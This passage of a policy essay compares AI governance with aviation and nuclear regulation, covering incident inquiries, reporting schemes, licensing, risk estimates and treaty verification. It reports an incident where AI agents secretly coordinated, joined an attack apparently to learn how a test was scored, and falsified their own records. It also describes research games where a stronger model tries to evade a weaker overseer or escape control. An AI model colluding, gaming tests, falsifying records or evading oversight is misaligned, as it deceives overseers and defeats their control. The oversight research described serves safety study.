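METR still learned a good deal from the roughly 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI gave it. OpenAI also invited it back twice when it found gaps in the data. METR established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and reported that OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions without saying so.

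But METR could not do the most important part of an accident investigator's job. A month earlier, it had said that a proper inquiry should trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. That would require running the models involved and searching their training data. METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and both the origins in training and the remedies were outside the investigation's scope. A reader of the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow.

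METR also acknowledged that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stood by its findings. An investigator with legal powers would not have this concern because it does not need an invitation.

Legal powers would not solve everything, because the evidence is less reliable than in aviation, where an aircraft cannot falsify its own flight recorder. At least 7% of the records that METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as it could tell. There was also so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. If that is right, AI may not get the long series of accidents from which aviation learned, which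 makes it more important to investigate each early one properly.

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for software. In 2021 President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the chair of a U.S. Senate hearing likened its role to the NTSB's. But the board could not compel evidence, and some of its members worked in the industry it was examining. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members during an inquiry. In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The earlier board's history suggests judging such a bill by whether it gives the new board power to compel evidence and protects members from dismissal.

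### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, passes on such warnings. A pilot, controller or mechanic who notices a hazard or makes a mistake sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and circulates the lesson. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it normally does not penalize someone who reported it within ten days. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify. The authorities give up some punishments and in return hear about mistakes they would otherwise never have discovered.

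Incident reporting is the part of aviation that carries over best to AI, because it does not require anyone to understand how a model works. It is useful where people see things go wrong and have a reason to keep quiet, as many people at AI companies do. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the European Union's AI Act by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators, as aviation does.

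Some laws already require AI developers to report incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also contain reporting duties. In California, a developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Several bills are before Congress, including the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which aims to improve how the government tracks AI incidents. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Capitol Releases. Failing to report would carry a penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day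 counting as a new violation, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (*AI Incident Reporting Act*).

These laws and bills resemble the aviation scheme less than the shared vocabulary suggests. NASA receives voluntary reports from individuals, while the AI measures mostly compel reports from companies. The House bill would keep the reports from the public but send them to the Commerce Department, which could use them to enforce the law as well as to respond to risks. NASA runs the aviation system because pilots did not trust the regulator with reports of their own mistakes.

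The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel open to developers and the public, but it would not protect whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that an employee could use the channel and then lose their job. To match aviation's system, legislators would need to require companies to report serious incidents and also give staff a protected channel that sends their reports to someone other than the enforcer.

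### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues took ICAO as one of their models in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforced them on its own developers. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised AI chips.

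ICAO sets standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an airline. Pressure to comply comes from other governments. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and when a regulator falls short, its country's airlines may not add routes to the United States. This works because an international flight has to land in another country, and that country can refuse it.

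Trager's import ban is much weaker than a refusal of landing rights, because AI services reach foreign customers over the internet and a copied model can cross a border on a disk. A government would also struggle to tell whether the maker of an imported product had used a forbidden model. The export ban is stronger, since few companies can make the most advanced chips, but it depends on cooperation among the countries that host those companies. Aviation also had the advantage that every state wanted its airlines to fly abroad and so had a reason to accept common rules. Trager's proposal leaves out military AI, just as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft.

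## Nuclear power: permission before operation, and its price

Nuclear regulation, unlike aviation regulation, has an equivalent of a permit to train an AI model. An American company needs the government's permission both to build a power reactor and to run it. Under similar rules, an AI developer would need a licence to train a frontier model and a licence to deploy it, and would get neither until it had shown a regulator that the danger was acceptably low.

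Opponents of AI rules cite the same industry as a warning, arguing that regulators made reactors so expensive that countries burned coal instead. Both arguments could be right, since a rule can prevent accidents and still do more harm than good.

### Licensing before the first commercial plant

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress opened it to business with a second Act in 1954, more because officials feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain than because the country needed electricity, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). Companies could now own reactors, but each reactor needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The first large plant built with private money, Dresden in Illinois, began commercial operation in 1960. The licensing rules therefore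 came before the industry, rather than in response to an accident at a commercial plant.

Requiring a license before operation was easier for nuclear power than it would be for AI. In 1954 the government owned the fuel and controlled most of the knowledge, so Congress was allowing companies to do something that had been illegal, whereas a licensing law for AI would restrict something companies already do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and lists this contrast between early state control and private dominance among the differences that limit the comparison. Britain opened a state-run nuclear power station in 1956, before it had a licensing law. It passed one in 1959, after a reactor fire at Windscale had spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland.

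In the United States, the AEC licensed reactors in two steps. It issued a construction permit if it accepted the company's safety analysis, and an operating licence once the finished plant met its requirements. Much was still uncertain, including, according to Walker and Wellock, how well steel would last under stress inside a reactor. The AEC could not write universal standards, so it judged each application separately, and it let construction begin on "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk. In 1956 the chairman of its outside advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". People who say that AI licensing must wait for a mature science of AI safety are therefore asking for more than the AEC had. But the AEC did understand the basic physics, and it had experimental reactors to learn from.

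The 1954 Act also told the AEC to promote the industry it regulated. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without hindering the industry's growth. One commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it was established. The next year the AEC let a group of utilities start building an unusual type of reactor on Lake Erie, despite its advisory committee's reservations. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant there and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. An AI regulator that also had to keep its country ahead of rivals would face the same conflict as the AEC.

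### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and researchers have not established that the small release of radiation killed anyone. The same kind of valve had stuck 18 months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the crew noticed in time, but the warning did not reach Pennsylvania. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms, and the power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. The companies had a stake in each other's safety because a second accident anywhere could have shut down all their plants.

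At Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet operators disabled safety systems to run a test on a reactor that was unstable at low power. Its designers knew it had dangerous features but had not properly explained them to the operators. The reactor exploded, and it had no Western-style containment building. About 30 people died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands.

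At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. The plant owner's staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of that size was possible, but the company had not raised its defences. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company and its regulators.

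All three plants had official permission to operate. Permission prevents accidents only if the regulator is independent enough to refuse it and has thought of the right hazards.

### How an operator shows that a reactor is safe

Engineers rely first on layers of protection. The fuel is a ceramic that holds most of the radioactive material. It sits in metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, which is inside a concrete containment building. Rods can stop the chain reaction, and separate systems cool the core, which stays dangerously hot for days after shutdown. Operators must also show that the plant would survive a list of assumed accidents, such as a broken pipe, even if one safety component failed at the same time.

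Probabilistic risk assessment adds numbers to this. Analysts start with something that could go wrong, list the safeguards that should respond, and multiply the probabilities along each path of the resulting diagram, called an event tree. The small one below uses invented figures. The grid connection fails once in 20 years (0.05 a year). Each of two backup generators has a 2% chance of failing, so both fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that power does not return before the core overheats.

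| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 | Safe |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 0.000018 | Safe |
| Both fail, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 0.000002 | Damaged |

On these figures, a loss of grid power would damage the core once in 500,000 years. Analysts repeat the calculation for fires, burst pipes and other starting events, and add the results to get the plant's core-damage frequency.

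As with an aircraft's duplicate flight computers, the result holds only if the generators fail independently. Suppose something disables both generators at once in one out of every 200 grid failures. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0054, and core damage becomes about 13 times as likely, or once in 37,000 years. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems. At Fukushima the flood disabled the generators and also wrecked the electrical equipment needed to restore power, so even the last branch of the tree was not independent of the earlier ones.

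The method has been most useful for finding neglected dangers. The first large study of this kind, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government and published in 1975, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break regulators had focused on. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary because reviewers had concluded the study understated its uncertainty. Two months later, a small leak and human error caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

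### One in 10,000 per reactor-year

The NRC uses a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) per reactor-year as a benchmark. The world has roughly 440 power reactors. If each were exactly at the benchmark, the expected number of damaged cores would be

440 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.044 a year, or one every 23 years.

Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the same rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected number of damaged cores is two. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including smaller partial meltdowns, such as the one on Lake Erie, would bring the count to about ten.

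This does not prove that the benchmark was badly wrong. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which brings the total to three. If accidents struck at random and two were expected, the chance of three or more would be about one in three. The NRC also adopted its benchmark after Three Mile Island, and the Soviet Union never designed Chernobyl to meet it. American plants have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate we would expect half an accident, and there has been one, at Three Mile Island. Even after 70 years, there have been too few accidents to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 per reactor-year from a risk two or three times as high. Regulators have to rely on the analysis, and they can only because most of the numbers in it come from pumps, valves and generators that have failed many times.

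### Khlaaf's challenge to AI companies

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (TIME, October 2023), Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has audited the safety of nuclear systems, argued that AI companies should accept obligations similar to those of nuclear operators if they believe their own comparisons with nuclear danger. A nuclear operator carries the burden of proof and has to define what the system is for, analyse how its parts could fail, and supply evidence before the regulator lets the system run.

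She charged that executives talk about extinction from hypothetical future systems while resisting strict rules on the systems they already sell. OpenAI is an obvious target for this criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, TIME reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and had told officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

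Those two positions are consistent if the licence applies only to models well above GPT-3. They are also convenient for the company, because they put the heaviest duties on products that did not yet exist. But a company's insincerity is not evidence about whether the rule is good. The stronger part of Khlaaf's argument concerns the burden of proof, and other researchers have made the same point. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

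Nobody could currently meet Khlaaf's standard for a frontier model. Engineers can analyse a reactor part by part because each part has a function and a failure rate, but a neural network has no such parts. A law that demanded nuclear-grade evidence would therefore amount to a ban until the science improved. Some people want such a ban, but they should argue for it openly. If the law did not demand that evidence, the regulator would have to rely on "competent judgment", as the AEC did, but with much less knowledge.

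### The Compton constant

One proposal would make AI developers calculate a figure like the core-damage frequency. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites the one-in-10,000 figure for reactors, which it treats as a legal requirement rather than a benchmark, and asks for an equally quantitative measure for AI. It calls the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control the "Compton constant". Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author, told the Guardian in May 2025 that AI companies should have to calculate this probability before they build such a system.

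The method begins with games between a strong AI, called Houdini, that tries to evade oversight, and a weaker one, called Guard, that tries to stop it. In one game Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a computer program and Guard looks for it. In another they act out an AI's attempt to escape from a company. The researchers score each model's skill on the Elo scale from chess, on which Guard's chance of winning is

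p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two players' scores. If Houdini is 400 points ahead at the game, Guard wins one time in 11. The researchers then plot skill at each game against a model's general ability and fit lines to the results.

Developers might control something much cleverer than any trusted overseer by working upwards in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps with a 90% chance each have about a 73% chance overall. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate before a judge, where a judge guessing at random would be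 right half the time.

The Compton constant, p, is one minus the chance of success. If the test recurs, the risk accumulates. If p stays constant and there is one test every τ months, the chance of still being in control after t months is (1 − p)^(t/τ). At p = 1% and one test a month, that chance falls to half after 69 months, less than six years.

The game results are not a forecast, and Engels and colleagues do not present them as one. Their models were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and the games are simple. A real estimate would have to assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the abilities of any model tested, that failures at different steps are independent, and that a real escape would resemble the game. The assumption of independence failed at Browns Ferry and Fukushima, and an AI that deceived one overseer might well help to deceive the next. The estimate would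 also assume that developers use this kind of oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using it in production.

The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton and the fear in the 1940s that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In the usual story, Compton accepted the first test because the calculated risk was small enough. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) traces the story to a magazine interview in which the limit was three in a million, and doubts that any calculation could have produced that number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made it up. The physicists' written analysis gave no probability. They argued from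 known physics that such a fire could not sustain itself, but admitted that the process might be more complicated than their analysis allowed.

So the precedent is an argument about a mechanism, which is better than a probability if the mechanism is well understood. Even then it can fail. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. There is no accepted mechanism to analyse for loss of control of AI, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that the subject still lacks the specificity and conceptual clarity it needs. It may still be worth requiring developers to publish an estimate with its workings, since critics could then see which failures the developers had considered. Rasmussen's study was useful for the same reason. But it would be a mistake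 to let a developer proceed because the estimate was low.

### Did regulation price nuclear power out?

The critics' argument starts from nuclear power's safety record. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal and 3 for gas. Most of the coal deaths come from air pollution. Chernobyl's death toll is disputed, but reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would come to only 0.6 per terawatt-hour, still well below gas or coal. A safety rule that stops a reactor and keeps a coal plant running can therefore cause deaths, even without counting its effect on the climate.

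American utilities ordered dozens of reactors between 1974 and 1978 and later cancelled all of them. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that tighter regulation had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation, partly because new rules forced builders to redo finished work. The engineer Jack Devanney blames the principle that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), he argues that ALARA sets no limit on how much protection regulators can demand, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, they can find it reasonable to require more.

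Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive. This suggests that American conditions, including regulation, were to blame for the steep rise there. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison left out interest during construction, which is large when a plant takes ten years to build, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. While South Korea was building reactors at low cost, suppliers were also forging safety certificates for reactor parts, which the authorities discovered in 2012.

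Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied why the cost of building American nuclear plants rose. Indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, which is the opposite of what happens with most manufactured goods.

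These results rule out the critics' simplest claim, that regulation explains all of the added cost, but they do not show how much it explains. Some of the "indirect" cost is regulatory, because inspections and paperwork are also counted as engineering and supervision. The causes are hard to separate because rules tightened in the same years that plants grew larger, interest rates rose and demand for electricity slowed. Regulation probably added a good deal to American costs, most wastefully when rules changed during construction, and poor project management added a good deal more.

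The over-regulation argument is incomplete when applied to AI. Nuclear power's good record comes from plants that operated under strict rules, so it isn't evidence of how unregulated plants would have performed. To show that a particular rule was wasteful, a critic has to show that plants would have been nearly as safe without it. AI has no comparable record, good or bad. Coal also weakens the critics' case, because governments let it spread for generations with little control over its smoke, and it killed far more people than nuclear power did. The argument does apply to AI in that delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI helped to discover.

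### Looser licensing since 2024

The United States has partly accepted the critics' case. Congress told the NRC to work faster in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires what the NRC calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, with an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

The first major change to the reactor rules under the order came in October 2026. Applicants may now rely on tests from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A second rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, where they had often taken several (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*,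 2026). In November the NRC limited the work of its outside advisory committee, which had reservations about the Lake Erie reactor in 1956, to novel and safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC has also proposed a broader licensing overhaul in a 553-page document, which Patel says may be the most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

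A proposal to abolish ALARA goes further than those measures, which mainly concern speed. The NRC would keep its maximum doses but drop the requirement to keep exposure as far below them as is reasonable. ALARA assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer, which is hard to test at low doses, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*. The NRC's chairman says that the change removes ambiguity and does not lower standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost, contrary to Devanney's reading, and that the NRC should keep and improve it. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, also quotes the radiation scientist Kathryn Higley, who likes parts of the proposal but worries that it leaves the limit for workers at 5 rem a year,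 when the international recommendation is an average of 2. Under ALARA, workers' average doses have been far below the limit.

Accident statistics will take a very long time to show whether looser licensing is safe. The United States has about 95 power reactors. If the chance of core damage doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 per reactor per year, the country could expect about one extra accident per century.

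AI is one of the reasons for the hurry, because data centres need electricity. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf objected that governments were weakening nuclear safety for the sake of AI. Anyone who now proposes to regulate AI "like nuclear power" has to specify whether they mean the rules of 1956, 1980 or 2026.

### Would licensing work for AI?

Nuclear licensing works partly because a reactor is large, expensive and fixed in place. The NRC knows where every American power reactor is and stations inspectors at each plant. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that a system like the international one for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The same conditions matter for a national licence. Training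 a frontier model meets them fairly well, since it takes a great many specialised chips and few companies can afford it. Running a finished model often does not, because anyone with a copy can do it on far fewer chips.

A licence to train would therefore be easier to enforce than a licence to operate, but the regulator would have less evidence when granting it, because there is no finished model to test before training. The AEC had a similar problem with construction permits. It could leave some questions until the plant was complete, because a reactor without fuel is harmless. A partly trained model may be dangerous, since it can already have harmful abilities and someone can steal it. A training licence would need to include checks during training and the power to stop the run, which goes beyond what a construction permit provided.

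Licensing could accommodate frequent updates to AI models. American reactor operators may alter a plant without asking the NRC first if a written evaluation shows that the change would not raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. AI developers could work under a similar rule, with set tests to determine which updates need approval. The tests would have to be much better than today's, because a small change to a model can have unexpected effects.

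The most serious difference between the two fields is that AI researchers do not agree on how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers disagree about probabilities, but they agree that the core must stay cool and the radioactive material must stay inside, so they know which safeguards to build and what to put in an event tree. Without similar agreement, an AI regulator could demand a lot of evidence that has no bearing on the real danger. For narrower dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, experts can describe the steps from the model to the harm, so a licence could set meaningful conditions.

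Nuclear liability law depends less on such a model. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators have had to carry insurance. They must now also contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps what they owe. Hatz notes that Trout has examined such arrangements as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, as the power companies did after Three Mile Island. It would do nothing about a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, which is what most worries the people who want licences.

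## Nuclear weapons: treaties, inspection and scarce materials

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons supports a different kind of rule from comparing it to nuclear power. Reactor licensing protects people from accidents, and a government can do it alone. Arms control restrains governments themselves, so it needs agreement among rivals and a way for them to check each other's compliance. Proposals for an international AI agency resemble arms control, so the record of reactor licensing is no evidence about whether such an agency would work.

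### The Baruch Plan

The United States first proposed to put all nuclear technology under international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity, leaving governments only the harmless ones. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

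The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all countries banning and destroying nuclear weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have let the Americans keep their monopoly through the transition while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own bomb programme. The commission approved the plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

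Scholars in Hatz's review give several reasons for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe point to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that rivals will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is plausible, but one case can't prove it. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused a more even-handed plan too.

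### The Agency and the Treaty

The next attempt was far more modest. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the civilian uses of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes its two tasks as promoting peaceful nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as possible, that nobody turns it to military use. Röhrlich, a historian of the Agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, and to draw public attention away from bombs.

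Most of the Agency's inspection work now comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Those five (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons in the meantime, and the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors.

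The two superpowers wanted this bargain because they expected many more countries to build bombs. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes their work on it as a tacit partnership. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the bargain became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both would benefit from preventing other countries from getting the bomb. The superpowers had no such common interest in 1946, when only one country had the bomb.

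### How inspectors account for material

The Agency follows uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in the right form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sets out the routine. Governments declare what nuclear material they have and where, and make the companies that run their plants keep accounts much as a bank does. For each area of a plant,

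expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments.

Inspectors compare this figure with what they find. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and check the building against its floor plan. They also leave seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure material that nobody has touched. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

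The Agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a good designer could build a bomb with an eighth to a half of these amounts. For the most sensitive material, the Agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting the loss.

Inspectors can have a 90% chance of detecting a theft without measuring everything. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium, and a thief needs 8 kilograms. If the thief empties eight cans, a quick look at 125 cans chosen at random has a 90% chance of finding an empty one. If the thief instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, a quick look would miss the losses, but so many cans are short that precisely measuring just 14 gives a better than 90% chance of finding one. Inspectors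 therefore make rough checks on many containers and precise checks on a few. The Agency's budget for this work was about $150 million in 2022.

The accounts cover only the sites a government declares. Iraq let inspectors into its declared sites while working on a bomb at secret ones, and came close to succeeding before the 1991 Gulf War. The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted it. Even under the protocol, according to Baker, inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

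Washington and Moscow checked each other's weapons under separate treaties. The first, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. From 1987, the two countries exchanged lists of missiles and bases and inspected a yearly quota of sites. They also posted teams of 30 monitors at a few missile factories to check any outgoing shipment large enough to contain a banned missile. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

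### Who acquired weapons anyway

President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight that might acquire them by 1973. Four of the eight eventually did: China, Israel, India and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. The other four, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, never have. Vermeer counts ten nuclear-armed states in all, although dozens had the means to build the weapons.

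India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, but in 1992 the Agency's measurements showed that it had not declared all its plutonium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the violation, but the Agency can only report violations to the UN, and other governments failed to stop the programme.

Baker finds no known major failure of the inspection system where the Additional Protocol applies, though a successful deception would be unknown. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan had less need for their own because they had American military protection. Vermeer accepts that sharing civilian nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied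 for peaceful use.

### Proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two of the company's other founders, calls for "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, restrict their deployment and demand audits. It could look for projects by tracking the use of computing power and electricity. Models well below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

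Altman repeated the call at a summit in India in February 2026 and stressed that such a body would have to react quickly, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He made a more detailed proposal in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum that would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology.

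Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also held up the Agency as a guide when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. But his plan of July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, starts from FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under federal supervision. Developers would submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Later, a model would have to pass before it could enter the American market. Hassabis hopes that international standards will grow out of this, but the first stage is a product safety rule that needs no treaty, so the nuclear precedent doesn't strengthen the case for it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics fear such rules would entrench the biggest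 companies, which already have the lawyers and staff to comply.

The authority OpenAI proposes would be much stronger than the Agency. The Agency checks whether nuclear material has gone missing, but it cannot forbid a government to run a reactor, and its reactor safety standards are largely advisory. A body that decides who may deploy which AI systems is closer to the one Baruch wanted, which was never created because the Soviet Union would not agree to it.

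Another defect of a faithful copy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it would exempt the countries already leading in AI, the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models. The missile treaties are a better precedent for an agreement between those two, because they bound the countries that led in nuclear weapons.

Other proposals copy the treaty's bargain. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stay out. This arrangement may deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, an old complaint about the nuclear treaty. As India's reactor suggests, a member could also put the shared benefits to a forbidden use.

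### Could anyone verify an AI treaty?

Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant and see what it does, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Baker suggests inspecting the chips instead. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors could then check snapshots from a random sample of chips against the developer's account of its training, much as they check a sample of plutonium cans against a plant's books.

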